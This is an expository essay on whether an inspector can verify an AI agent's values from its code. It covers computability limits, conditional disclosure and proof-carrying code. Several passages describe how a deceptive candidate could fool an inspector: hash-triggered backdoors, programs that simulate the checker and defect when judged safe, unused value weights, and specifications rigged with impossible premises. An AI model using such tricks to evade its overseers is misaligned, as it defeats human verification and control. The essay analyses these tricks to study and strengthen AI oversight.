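Armstrong's *Beyond algorithmic equivalence* uses anchoring bias to show how code can help distinguish a preference from a mistake. People who have just seen a random number will name a price closer to that number. In Armstrong's model, a person's valuation of an object is the average of three subroutines, which estimate how much they need it, how they feel on seeing it and what similar objects are worth. The random number has a quarter of the weight in the final price. If the code feeds the number into the subroutines for need and similarity,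 its influence looks like a mistake, because a random number has no bearing on either. If the number goes into the subroutine for feelings, the person may enjoy naming prices close to numbers they have just seen. The two programs can give the same prices, but the difference in their code gives a reason to call the effect a bias in the first and a preference in the second.

Armstrong doesn't think this escapes the theorem. Someone still has to decide that influence on the need subroutine counts as error, and the program's structure doesn't contain that decision. The hope is that an inspector with the code could rely on weaker assumptions than an observer without it.

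A reader of the essay was more optimistic, suggesting that in practice differences in wiring always show up in behavior if one varies the inputs enough. The reader also didn't find it obvious why anyone should care about a difference that could never show up. Armstrong agreed that an observer could detect the differences in such clean examples, but thought a few stray connections would make this much harder.

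SelfBot and SumBot support the reader's view, since changing the deal was enough to tell them apart. The reversed signs also seem not to matter to an inspector that only wants to know what the candidate will do. A program that picks the highest paperclip count and one that picks the lowest value of minus the paperclip count will do the same thing in every deal.

The division between planner and reward matters to such an inspector in at least one case, when the candidate builds a more capable successor with a new, rational planner and the old reward function. The successor collects paperclips if the candidate was a rational agent that wanted them, but destroys them if the candidate was an anti-rational agent that hated them. The code may show which division is right, because the inspector can look for the part that the program would copy into a successor and the parts that it would replace.

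Armstrong takes a stronger position in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, arguing that an agent's preferences are an interpretation people adopt for a purpose, not a fact about the world. In his view, humans agree about one another's preferences because evolution gave them similar machinery for empathy, and an observer without it would have no reason to reach the same verdicts. A commenter replied that he does prefer a happy life to one of pure agony, and that anyone who denied this would be factually wrong. He compared preferences to temperature, where the numbers on the scale are arbitrary but some things are still hotter than others.

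The commenter seems to be right about agents with a readable goal and a separate routine that pursues it. Once an inspector has ruled out unused functions, overrides and misleading symbols, there is little left that a rival interpretation could explain. Armstrong's position is stronger for an agent without such a clean division, and stronger still for an AI from another dimension, where an inspector built by humans can't rely on shared instincts to make up for the missing division.

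### What verified values would buy

A humane candidate has a reason to hide w, the weight it gives to human lives, from an inspector that might take advantage of the candidate. At w = 1 the candidate cooperates whatever the inspector does, so an inspector that verified w could defect and get 3 instead of 2. The candidate would then value the outcome at 3 instead of 4.

In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) analyse bargaining between players with secrets of this kind. Their example is a dispute between two countries over a territory. Country 1 proposes a division, and if country 2 refuses, they fight. Country 2 knows whether its army is weak or strong, but country 1 doesn't.

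To see why they might fight, suppose the territory is worth 1, each side loses 0.1 by fighting, and country 2 wins 70 per cent of the time if it is strong and 30 per cent if it is weak. A strong country 2 then expects 0.6 from war, and a weak one expects 0.2. Country 1 thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that country 2 is strong. It could offer 0.6, which country 2 would accept in either case, and keep 0.4. If it offers 0.2 instead, it keeps 0.8 nine times in ten and fights a strong army one time in ten, for an average of 0.74. So it makes the low offer, and the countries go to war whenever country 2 is strong.

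Both countries would do better if a strong country 2 could prove its strength. When players can prove such things, secrecy often breaks down by itself, because the strong reveal their strength and everyone infers that those who stay silent are weak. In this example, however, inspectors who assess the army will also learn which of two places is country 2's weak point. Country 1 gains 0.1 from a sneak attack on the right place and loses 0.2 from attacking the wrong one, so it will attack only if it knows which is which. If country 2 loses 0.3 in the attack, a strong country 2 that let the inspectors in would end up with 0.3, half of what it expects from war, so it keeps them out.

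DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is a device that makes disclosure conditional. Each player submits a rule that reads the other player's rule and determines the player's move and whether the player's secret is revealed. Country 2's rule could admit the inspectors only if country 1's rule commits country 1 to an agreed division and no sneak attack. Suppose that under this division country 2 gets 0.7 if it is strong and 0.2 if it is weak. Country 1 then averages 0.75 instead of 0.74, a strong country 2 gets 0.7 instead of 0.6, and nobody fights.

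By their folk theorem, such devices can achieve a set of payoffs in equilibrium if and only if some joint plan produces it and each player, knowing only its own secret, expects at least as much as it could secure while the others punished it. The others keep their secrets from a player they are punishing, since it could use them to defend itself. An earlier theorem by Forges, for players who can commit themselves but can't prove their secrets, also required that nobody gain by lying. The agreement above fails that condition, because a weak country 2 would gain by passing for a strong one and collecting 0.7. DiGiovanni and Clifton don't need the condition because players in their model can't disclose false secrets.

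They also describe a program that puts this into practice without requiring the players to submit identical rules. It extends Oesterheld's simulating program, which cooperates outright with probability e, by making the program's disclosure, as well as its move, depend on what the opponent does in simulation. The players' programs share random numbers so that they cooperate outright at the same time. A player that deviates can gain at most (1 − e)⁻² − 1 times the largest payoff in the game, or about 2 per cent of it when e is 0.01. A program can't work out from the shared random numbers how deep in the chain of simulations it is, so it can't use them to single out the real game.

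A player that shares its full source code may reveal its private information before any condition on sharing that information applies. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the code for the player's strategy separate from the code that holds its private information, so that it can show only the strategy. They also imagine a sealed box in which copies of the two agents read each other's full code and report back only what the rules allow. If a copy tries to send out anything more, the box deletes its contents.

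All of these results assume that disclosure is verifiable, meaning that a player may disclose nothing but cannot disclose anything false. This assumption is standard in this branch of economics. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that it is hard in practice to show that the shared code governs a player's behaviour. They also doubt that separately trained neural networks could read each other's commitments unless their developers had coordinated beforehand. Clifton asks how hard it would be for an agent with an explicit utility function to prove how much utility that function assigns to conflict relative to peace.

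The sealed box doesn't solve this problem. The inspector's copy could accurately report that the candidate's program contains the line "weight = 1". But if the program never calls the function that uses the weight, the inspector would have a false belief about what the candidate values.

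## What no inspection procedure can decide for every program

The line "weight = 1" would not mislead an inspector that could determine, for any program, whether a given line ever affects what the program does. The inspector would also like to determine whether a program will ever seize the extra S. Nobody can build a tool that does either for every program. Logicians proved this between the 1930s and the 1950s, and the proof covers every inspector that follows a procedure, however intelligent it is.

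### The halting problem

A question about programs is undecidable if no single procedure answers it correctly, in finite time, for every program. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program eventually stops on a given input. Running the program gives an answer only if the program stops, since one that is still running after a year might stop a minute later.

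Suppose a procedure called HALTS could always determine correctly whether a program stops on a given input. We could then use it to write a program called Contrary, which takes the text of any program p and uses HALTS to check whether p would stop if given its own text. If the answer is yes, Contrary loops forever, and if the answer is no, it stops at once. When Contrary is given its own text, it therefore loops forever if HALTS answers that Contrary stops, and stops if HALTS answers that Contrary loops forever. HALTS is wrong either way, so no such procedure exists.

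Textbooks usually credit this result to Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) points out that Turing's paper never discusses halting and that he designed his machines to run forever. Stephen Kleene gave the self-referential argument in 1952, and Martin Davis named the problem in 1958. Turing did prove that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever print a given symbol. That problem is equivalent to the halting problem, and it is closer to the inspector's question of whether a program will ever seize the S.

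### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation, generalizes the halting result to show that every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it, and semantic if it depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs.

The proof shows that a procedure for deciding any such property would also solve the halting problem.

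1. Suppose a procedure called CHECK can determine whether any program has the property K, which might be "cooperates with every opponent".
2. Let Silent be a program that runs forever on every input and never answers. Assume that Silent lacks K. (If it has K, the same argument works for the property of lacking K, which CHECK can also decide.)
3. Since K is non-trivial, some program has it. Call that program G.
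4. Take any program p and any input x, and write a new program, T. When T receives an input, it first runs p on x and ignores the result. It then does whatever G would do with the input that T received.
5. If p stops on x, T behaves exactly like G, so T has K. If p never stops on x, T never gets past its first step. It then behaves like Silent and lacks K.
6. CHECK's answer about T therefore reveals whether p stops on x. No procedure can reveal that for every p and x, so CHECK can't exist.

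CHECK only has to read T's text, so the proof applies to an inspector that reads code without running it. The proof doesn't apply to syntactic properties, such as whether a program has fewer than a hundred lines, which a simple procedure can determine.

### Safe only if a puzzle has no solution

A dishonest candidate could use the program T by making its first step a search for the solution to a puzzle and its second step seizing the S. The program eventually seizes the S if the puzzle has a solution, and never does otherwise. To certify every safe program of this form, an inspector would have to recognise every unsolvable puzzle.

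Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives a version that depends on a famous open problem. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. In simplified form, the program is:

```
n = 4
while n is the sum of two primes:
    n = n + 2
seize the S
```

The program is short and easy to understand, and it is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Mathematicians have checked the conjecture up to 4 × 10^18 without finding an exception, but a proof that the program is safe would also prove the conjecture, which was still open in November 2026. Pérez-Acle tested the program for up to a million steps, and it passed every test. He also tested a control program based on the false conjecture that every square is below one million, and it failed at step 1,001.

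Some safe programs also can't be proved safe in a particular proof system. Suppose a program searches through every proof in Peano arithmetic and seizes the S if it finds one that 0 = 1. The program is safe if Peano arithmetic is consistent. Since Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, an inspector that relies on it can't clear the program. An inspector that uses PA+1, which adds the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent, can clear it, but not a similar program that searches through PA+1's proofs.

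### Values in the text and values in conduct

These results create a dilemma for an inspector looking for values. It can treat a value as a feature of the program's text, such as a stored weight on human lives. A simple search will find the weight, but the weight need not govern what the program does. Or the inspector can treat a value as a feature of behavior, such as a disposition to leave S for the people who need it. This is what matters to humanity, but it is a non-trivial semantic property, so no procedure can decide for every program whether the program has it.

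The inspector also has no procedure that can decide, for every program, whether the program uses the weight. Rice's theorem doesn't directly cover this question, since two programs can give the same outputs while only one of them uses the weight. But if a program uses the weight only after it has solved a puzzle, then whether it ever uses the weight depends on whether the puzzle has a solution. Changing the weight from 1 to 0 can't settle the question for every deal either, because the inspector would have to determine whether the two versions of the program always behave alike, which is undecidable.

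The problem remains even if the candidate's program always gives an answer. Suppose that when n units of S are at stake, the program spends n steps trying to solve a puzzle, then seizes the S if it has found a solution and acts humanely if it hasn't. An inspector can learn what the program does in any particular deal by running it, but the program is humane in every deal only if the puzzle has no solution. Pérez-Acle uses a similar construction to show that questions about infinitely many inputs can be undecidable even when programs are guaranteed to finish.

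In a simple enough program, an inspector can prove that the weight decides every move. The dilemma shows only that no procedure can settle this for every program.

### Confirming violations and confirming compliance

Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that always gives a correct yes or no answer. An inspector might settle for a procedure that eventually clears every safe program and never clears an unsafe one, even if it sometimes runs forever. Pérez-Acle examines which kinds of conduct an inspector could confirm in this way.

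Pérez-Acle models a gatekeeper that reads programs and decides which may run. It has one rulebook for programs it may allow and another for programs it must refuse. Each program a rulebook covers must have a certificate, which is finite evidence that a machine can check. Finding the certificate may take any amount of time. He asks whether the two rulebooks together could cover every program correctly, and considers three rules separately.

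| Rule | Can a certificate confirm every violation? | Can a certificate confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform the forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whichever of two secrets the program holds | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

A certificate that a program takes the forbidden action is the number of steps after which it does so. A checker can run a copy of the program for that many steps and observe the action. Safe programs cannot all have certificates of safety, because those certificates would also prove, for every puzzle without a solution, that no solution exists. An inspector could then search for a solution and a certificate at the same time. One of the searches would have to succeed, so the inspector would have solved the halting problem.

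Confidentiality is harder, because the inspector has to compare two reports that may never end. Suppose a program publishes a zero immediately if it holds the first secret, but only after solving a puzzle if it holds the second. If the puzzle has no solution, the second report stays empty, so the program leaks which secret it holds. But no finite observation can distinguish a report that will stay empty from one that is slow, so the inspector can't confirm every leak. It can't confirm every case of compliance either, since another program might publish its secret only if it solves the puzzle.

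A program that answers requests only after solving a puzzle breaks the rule about answering them if the puzzle has no solution, and no finite wait can show that it has none. Compliance is no easier to confirm. A second program could work on the puzzle for n steps when it receives request number n, and refuse to answer if it has found a solution. It answers every request only if the puzzle has no solution.

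Pérez-Acle proves that a certificate can confirm a kind of visible conduct only when a finite record settles it and nothing the program does later could undo it. "Publishes a signed statement before its first move" qualifies, but "Never seizes the S" doesn't, because the program might seize it at the next step. As a consequence, if a rule about visible conduct allows some programs and forbids others, no rulebook can cover every program in the group that contains Silent, the program that never does anything visible.

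Concern for human lives seems to combine several such rules. A humane agent would never seize S that patients need, and it would eventually help whenever someone asked. An inspector could confirm that an agent would seize S that patients need by watching a copy do so, but it might never be able to confirm that the agent had failed to help. It would also fail to confirm some humane agents as humane.

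### The safe program that a rulebook misses

A rulebook that clears only safe programs will fail to clear some safe ones, and Pérez-Acle shows how to write one of these. The program searches for a certificate, valid under the rulebook, that clears the program itself, and takes the forbidden action if it finds one. If such a certificate existed, the rulebook would have cleared an unsafe program. So if the rulebook never clears unsafe programs, no such certificate exists, and the program searches forever. It is therefore safe, but the rulebook cannot clear it.

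The omitted program consists of the rulebook's checking procedure plus a fixed amount of extra code. If the checking procedure is n bits long, the omitted program is about n bits long too. Adding this program to the rulebook doesn't help, because the longer rulebook omits another program. Pérez-Acle built such programs for four simple certifiers, 64 to 409 characters long. The extra code was 938 to 949 characters long. None of the certifiers cleared the program written against it, and none of those programs took the forbidden action in 100,000 steps.

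Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, use a similar program to compare AI systems with people. They call a system accurate if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer, and trusted if people assume it is accurate. Their program runs the system on the program's own text. If the system answers that the program always stops, the program loops forever. Otherwise, it stops. An accurate system therefore can't give that answer, so the program does stop. Anyone who trusts the system can work this out, even though the system has to decline to answer. The paper extends the result to a general class of program properties, including some that matter for safety.

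If humanity trusts its inspector, the paperclip AI could submit a harmless program that people could prove safe but the inspector could not clear. This doesn't mean people reason better than any machine, and Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim that it does. A second AI that trusted the inspector could follow the same argument and clear the program. Someone could then write another program that the second AI could not clear.

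### What a time limit changes

Real programs don't run forever, and the computer that divides the S can impose a limit of T steps. Whether a program seizes the S within T steps is decidable, since the inspector can find out by running it for T steps.

Pérez-Acle proves that, in the worst case, no always-correct checker can reach an answer by reading a program's code much faster than by running the program. For any checker, he constructs a program that runs the checker on the program's own text and then does the opposite of what the checker predicted. If the checker outputs "safe" with enough time left, the program takes the forbidden action, and if it outputs "unsafe", the program does nothing. A checker that is always right must therefore still be running when the time limit T is nearly reached. Its running time has to grow in proportion to T, even though the program's length grows only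 with the number of digits in T.

In one simulation, Pérez-Acle wrote such a program against each of eight checkers, for limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran the program for the full limit was right every time. The other seven were wrong at every limit. They included one that ran the program for half the limit, one that searched the code for the forbidden instruction, one that always permitted, one that always forbade and one that decided by coin toss.

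Limiting memory gives a similar result. A machine with m bits of memory has 2^m possible states. If it runs for 2^m steps without taking the forbidden action, it has repeated a state and will loop forever, so whether it ever takes that action is decidable. But even 300 bits, less than 40 bytes, allow about 2 × 10^90 states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Pérez-Acle also shows that an always-correct checker needs nearly as much memory as the largest programs it checks. An inspector much smaller than the candidate therefore can't be right about every program the candidate could run.

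A time limit is more useful for verifying a promise than for verifying values. In the division of S, the candidate's program has only one input, so the inspector can run it on that input for the full limit before the deal. But the candidate's values concern every situation it might meet, so the inspector would have to repeat the run for each one.

### How often the obstacle arises

Pérez-Acle also measured how often ordinary programs are unsafe. He generated 2.2 million random programs for a simple machine, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions, and ran each for a fixed number of steps to see whether it took the forbidden action. Only 1.6 per cent were unsafe.

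| Length of the test | Unsafe 24-instruction programs that the test missed |
|---|---|
| 8 steps | 30.2% |
| 16 steps | 2.9% |
| 32 steps | 0.2% |

Across all program lengths, a test of 64 steps missed two unsafe programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. Longer programs needed longer tests, so no fixed test length would be enough for every program. But the random programs that took the forbidden action nearly always took it early.

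By contrast, the confidentiality tests wrongly rejected between 0.03 and 0.37 per cent of the compliant programs, depending on program length, however long the tests ran. In every case that Pérez-Acle examined, the program published the same endless report for both secrets but at different speeds, so one report was longer than the other whenever the test stopped.

Other work also suggests that hard cases are rare among random programs. In *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt*, Calude and Stay prove that, for programs of a given length, it is possible to calculate a time after which a program still running has as small a chance as desired of ever stopping. In *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013) give a quick procedure that settles the halting problem for almost all programs on one standard kind of Turing machine, a simple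 theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The procedure works largely because the tape has an end and almost every random program soon runs off it. The proof fails for machines whose tape is endless in both directions.

These results offer an inspector only limited reassurance, because nobody picks an agent's program at random. Hamkins and Miasnikov use C++ as a comparison. If strings with syntax errors counted as programs, almost every C++ program would do nothing, but we would learn nothing from this about the programs people write. Pérez-Acle likewise warns that his figures don't estimate how deployed agents behave. He concludes that the obstacle arises in adversarial cases rather than typical ones.

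### Whether general AI is unverifiable

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (June 2026) draws a much stronger conclusion from the same theorems. He argues that no system can be both genuinely general and certifiably safe as it changes. For an AI that doesn't change, Rice's theorem rules out an inspector that covers unlimited inputs. Limiting the inspector to finite machines doesn't solve the problem, he argues, because Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no procedure can list all the statements that hold in every finite structure. For AIs that rewrite their own code, Gumbau Mezquita proves that, under certain kinds of self-modification, no algorithm can determine for every program whether the next rewrite will preserve its safety. He concludes that only an AI whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting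 certificate.

No algorithm can decide for every program whether all its future versions will be safe, but a particular program may still have a proof that covers all of them. For example, suppose that each rewrite adds 2 to the number a program returns, and that returning 3 means seizing the S. A program that always returns 1 is safe now but will be unsafe after one rewrite, so this kind of rewriting meets the conditions of Gumbau Mezquita's theorem. A program that starts by returning 4 will return 6, then 8, and so on. Its behaviour changes with every rewrite, but every version is safe because it returns an even number.

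His argument about practical inspection has a similar gap. He shows that any inspector that checks a program's answers on a finite list of inputs will pass a series of programs that are unsafe because they behave badly on every input outside the list. But the theorem covers only inspectors that look at answers. An inspector that read the code of one of these programs would see the instruction to behave badly outside the list.

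*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) reaches a related conclusion and gives an example in which source code also helps. Each program in the example takes a number between 0 and 1 and returns 1 if the number is above a threshold. The program counts as aligned if its threshold is at most 0.05. Tests at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 can't distinguish a threshold of 0.04 from one of 0.06, and any finite set of tests will fail to distinguish some aligned program from a misaligned one. But an inspector with the code can read the threshold.

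Gumbau Mezquita also argues that an AI supervising another AI would have to be as general as the one it supervises, and so would need a supervisor of its own. This seems wrong for a supervisor that checks proofs, because a proof checker can be far simpler than the system that wrote the proof. Lean, which checked the mostly AI-written proofs about program games, is one example.

Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an inspector can in principle verify a single fixed system on finite hardware by exhaustive search, although the search may take far too long to carry out. He also says that whether a particular system ever becomes unsafe is an empirical question that no general theorem can answer. Agarwal adds that Rice's theorem does not strictly cover today's language models, because they have fixed context windows and limited numerical precision. The obstacle to checking these models is the amount of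 computation required. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, doubts that general guarantees are possible but acknowledges that these worst-case results don't make every restricted system hard to verify.

### One procedure and one program

This debate began before the 2026 papers. In 2021, Alfonseca and colleagues published a version of the puzzle argument and concluded that nobody could guarantee containment of a superintelligent AI. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, replied that their theorem concerns a procedure for arbitrary programs, while engineers want to know about particular ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Alfonseca and colleagues had also assumed that a superintelligent AI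 might run arbitrary programs as part of its thinking, and CSER answered that its designers could build it not to.

The forum post *Rice’s Theorem says that AIs can’t determine much* asks how one agent could ever establish which decision theory another uses by reading its code, when Rice's theorem seems to forbid it. Commenters gave the same answer as CSER, that a limit on what can be decided for programs in general doesn't prevent proofs about particular ones. For example, a program that only returns 0 provably halts.

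Undecidability doesn't arise for a single program. The program is either safe or unsafe, so one of two trivial procedures, "always answer safe" and "always answer unsafe", is right about it. Finding out which one can be very hard for the inspector, as the Goldbach program shows, but that difficulty comes from the particular program and not from Rice's theorem.

### When the candidate chooses the program

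CSER also observed that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. This is reassuring if the candidate's designers want others to understand it, but a mimic has good reason to make the effort. The mimic can choose its program after reading the inspector's code, so the inspector has to prepare for the worst program the mimic could find.

A mimic would have little use for the Goldbach program because it wouldn't know whether the program would ever seize the S. It needs a program that it knows will seize the S, but the inspector must be unable to prove this. It could choose a secret message, calculate its hash, and submit a program that seizes the S if it ever receives a message with that hash. The program answers every message almost at once, so the halting problem isn't what stops the inspector. The inspector can see the comparison in the code, but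 with a good 256-bit hash, finding the message would take about 2^256 guesses, and the inspector can't tell whether anyone knows it. An honest candidate might use the same instruction to recognise a password from its owner.

The mimic doesn't need a secret to fool an inspector that always gives a quick verdict. It can submit a program that runs the inspector's procedure on itself and seizes the S if the verdict is "safe", like the programs Pérez-Acle wrote against his checkers.

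The inspector can protect itself by accepting only programs it can prove safe, as DUPOC does, but it then refuses some honest candidates. Suppose a fraction h of the candidates it can't settle are honest, honest candidates cooperate with an inspector that accepts them, and every candidate defects against an inspector that refuses it. Accepting one of these candidates earns the inspector 2 if it is honest and 0 if it is a mimic, or 2h on average. Refusing earns 1. The inspector should therefore accept them only if more than half are honest. But h is likely to fall, because mimics will choose programs the inspector can't settle, and honest candidates that know the inspector's rule have a reason to avoid such programs.

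## Building agents whose properties can be proved

No inspector can determine for every program whether it meets a given standard. An inspector can instead publish a standard and reject any candidate that doesn't prove that its program meets the standard. The candidate then has the hard work of choosing a program whose properties it can prove, and the inspector only has to check the proof.

### Programs that arrive with a proof

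Computer scientists devised this arrangement, called proof-carrying code, in the 1990s for machines that run strangers' programs. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, by Necula and Lee, describes a version for an operating system's kernel, the core program that controls the rest of the machine. The kernel publishes a safety policy, and anyone who wants to run a program inside the kernel attaches a proof that the program obeys it.

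The procedure set out by Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, works as follows, with the inspector in the place of the kernel.

1. The inspector publishes rules for each operation, along with what must be true when the program starts and when it ends.
2. The candidate writes a program and marks each loop with an invariant, a statement that is true every time the program reaches that point.
3. Simple software works through the program and derives a verification condition, a logical formula whose truth guarantees that the program obeys the policy.
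4. The candidate proves the formula and sends the proof with the program. The inspector derives the formula again for itself, so the candidate can't substitute an easier one, and checks the proof.

For example, suppose the policy forbids taking more than 50 units of S, and the candidate submits this program:

```
taken = 0
while taken + 10 <= 50:
    taken = taken + 10
```

The candidate's invariant is "taken is at most 50". The verification condition requires that the invariant hold at the start, so 0 must be at most 50, and that each round preserve it, so if taken + 10 is at most 50, the new value, taken + 10, must be at most 50. Both parts are trivially true, and together they cover any number of rounds. If someone changed the last 10 to 60, the inspector would derive a false formula, and no proof of it would pass. Necula points out that tampering nearly always invalidates the proof, and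 that if an altered package still passes, its code is safe too.

The method also rules out the mimic that seizes the S when it receives a secret message. This program breaks a policy against seizing even if nobody knows the message, so a sound proof system contains no proof that it complies. An honest candidate that used the same instruction to recognise a password would have to rewrite its program.

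The inspector still has to trust its policy and its checker. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if an AI writes nonsense proofs, because the checker rejects them. That is right about careless provers, but a hostile one would look for errors in the checker. Tristan Stérin used Claude Opus 4.6 to search proof assistants for such errors and found seven ways to make one of them, Rocq, accept a proof of a false statement. Rocq's developers have fixed these errors. An inspector can reduce the risk by running several independently written checkers, or by using one that has itself been verified. *Keel* (2026) describes a verified checker for small programs that users load into the Linux kernel. Its developers also fed it about 64 million altered certificates to test their proof's assumptions, such as how the compiled code behaves on a real machine. The checker never crashed,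 hung or leaked memory.

### Which programs the inspector must accept

Pérez-Acle's admission theorem gives the conditions under which an inspector can operate in this way. Let P be the set of safe programs and O the set of programs the inspector must accept. The inspector needs a set A that contains everything in O and nothing outside P. If it must always reach a verdict, it can do its job exactly when some such A is decidable. If it may keep a candidate waiting, it needs only an A whose members it can eventually confirm.

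If the inspector has to accept every safe program, O equals P and the limits from Rice's theorem apply again. The task can be easy if it has to accept fewer programs. In Pérez-Acle's example, the inspector only has to accept two-instruction programs that load a number and return it. It can recognise these from their text, and all of them are safe. For the division of S, humanity could similarly publish one approved program and promise to accept only that.

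Short lists leave out many safe programs. Pérez-Acle measured this on every possible machine with three, four or five internal states. A list that accepted only machines with no forbidden operation never accepted an unsafe one, but the share of safe machines it accepted fell from 71.9 per cent at three states to 47.3 per cent at five. When the requirement was to keep a secret, a list of machines that publish nothing covered 35.3 per cent of the compliant machines at three states and 10.9 per cent at five. Better methods leave out fewer. On all 483,641 programs of up to four instructions in one simple language, his certificate methods settled 98.2 per cent of the safety cases without an error.

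### Machines that halt

A designer could build agents from parts that already have proofs, instead of waiting for candidates to find them. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) starts from a finite set of models with a desired property and a finite set of operations that preserve it. Anything a designer builds from these in finitely many steps also has the property, so there are infinitely many provably aligned systems, even though no procedure can recognise every aligned one.

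Their clearest example is halting. A layer of a neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic, so a network with finitely many layers always finishes. If its input is L bits long, a checker could in principle try all 2^L inputs. Melo and colleagues suggest a method that takes less computation. It runs a judge function on each output and replaces any rejected output with a harmless default, so the combined system always satisfies the judge.

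The guarantee can fail when a designer puts the network in a loop, as in an AI agent that acts, observes the result and acts again. The loop may never end, and the judge evaluates only one output at a time. A judge that allowed transfers of up to one unit of S would approve a thousand such transfers in a row. Melo and colleagues would therefore require every agent to reach a final state within a limited number of steps, such as 2^80, and to have few enough final states, perhaps 2^5, that specialists could examine each one. The step limit is generous, since a machine doing 10^18 steps a second would take two weeks to reach it.

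Melo and colleagues acknowledge that halting makes alignment decidable but doesn't make an agent aligned. The same method can build a provably misaligned machine. They also take the judge function as given, and note that some people think an accurate one may be impossible to compute because human values can contradict each other. Even with a perfect judge, the filter works as a commitment, and the agent's outputs would still pass if the only goal of the network inside it were to make paperclips.

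### What machine-checked proofs cover now

The standard example of a verified program is seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C code. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), its proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, or about 23 lines of proof per line of code. The proof shows that the code does exactly what a detailed specification requires on every input, a property called functional correctness.

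AI has since made proofs much easier to produce. In October 2026, Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem, according to *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026). Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026).

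According to *Pre-QED* (2026), the exact property is that for every input smaller than 64 megabytes, the program ends normally, without a memory error or a failed internal check, however the modelled operating system responds. The project reused the libraries' fuzz harnesses instead of writing a new specification for each library. These harnesses are small programs that feed a library random inputs to look for crashes. Some also check other things, such as whether a file is unchanged after compression and decompression, and the proofs cover those checks too. *Pre-QED* questions whether programs written for testing are a good basis for verification.

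These proofs establish less about each library than the seL4 proof does about its kernel. A library that always ends normally could still compute the wrong answer, unless its harness checks the answer.

A second project had AI agents verify xv6, a small operating-system kernel, down to the bytes of its compiled code, and found 11 bugs. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) proves, among other properties, that the kernel does not crash. The proofs don't yet show that every process keeps making progress, or that one process can't leak data to another. This fits Pérez-Acle's analysis, in which a rule against doing something is easier to handle than a rule about eventually responding or keeping a secret.

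People usually still decide what to prove. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026) had AI agents build proofs for a decoder in liblzma, a widely used compression library. The agents worked over 1,595 sessions, while humans controlled the specifications and the Rocq proof assistant checked the proofs.

### Why caring has no specification

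A specification is the exact statement that a proof about a program establishes. For example, the specification for "this code never makes a memory error" is that every address the program reads or writes lies in memory it holds at that moment. Each term refers to the state of the machine, so the statement means the same thing for a compression library as for the paperclip AI.

The claim "This agent cares about others' welfare" has no such translation. Someone would have to define whom the agent should count, what makes their lives go well, how to weigh one person's loss against another's gain, and which part of a program's behaviour amounts to caring. The table shows what happens as claims about the candidate get closer to what the inspector wants to know.

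| Claim about the candidate | Can a machine check a proof of it? | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| It never runs the routine that seizes the extra S | Yes | Harm by any other route |
| It always picks the move with the highest score, and the score rises with the variable "lives" | Yes | Whether "lives" counts living people |
| It always picks the move that keeps the most people alive | Only within a formal model of the world | Whether the model is right |
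| It cares about others' welfare | No, because nobody has stated it formally | |

AI can write both specifications and proofs, but so far its specifications are much less reliable. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) collects the evidence. In one study, an AI agent produced formal versions of graduate-level mathematical statements. Of these, 89.5 per cent were valid code, but only 60.5 per cent had the intended meaning. Another test gave an AI the false step "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51" to translate (the correct answer is 45). The AI quietly declared x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, so anything follows from the premise, and the false step became provable. A candidate allowed to write its own specification could do this on purpose, for example by proving that it never seizes the S in any world that meets some impossible condition.

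In proof-carrying code, the inspector sets the policy, which prevents that trick, but the inspector can still choose the wrong policy. As Tolmach and Klaus write, "a valid proof of the wrong property is still the wrong result".

### The case for provably safe AI and the replies to it

Supporters of provably safe AI want guarantees to come from an agent's design. Melo and colleagues argue that alignment should be a property of the architecture instead of something that developers impose on an arbitrary model afterwards. A proof, unlike a test, covers the inputs on which a deceptive agent would misbehave only after passing inspection. An inspector that only checks proofs also doesn't need to be as capable as the agent it inspects. The main practical objection used to be the amount of work needed to produce proofs, which has fallen steeply.

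Critics reply that the hard part is now getting the specification right. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying agents built on language models, found that automatic translations of plain-language rules into formal ones usually have correct syntax but often have the wrong meaning, so a proof based on them can give false assurance. *FormalJudge* (2026), which proposes using formal verification to oversee agents, warns that knowledge of these methods could help adversaries design agents that satisfy a specification while pursuing hidden objectives.

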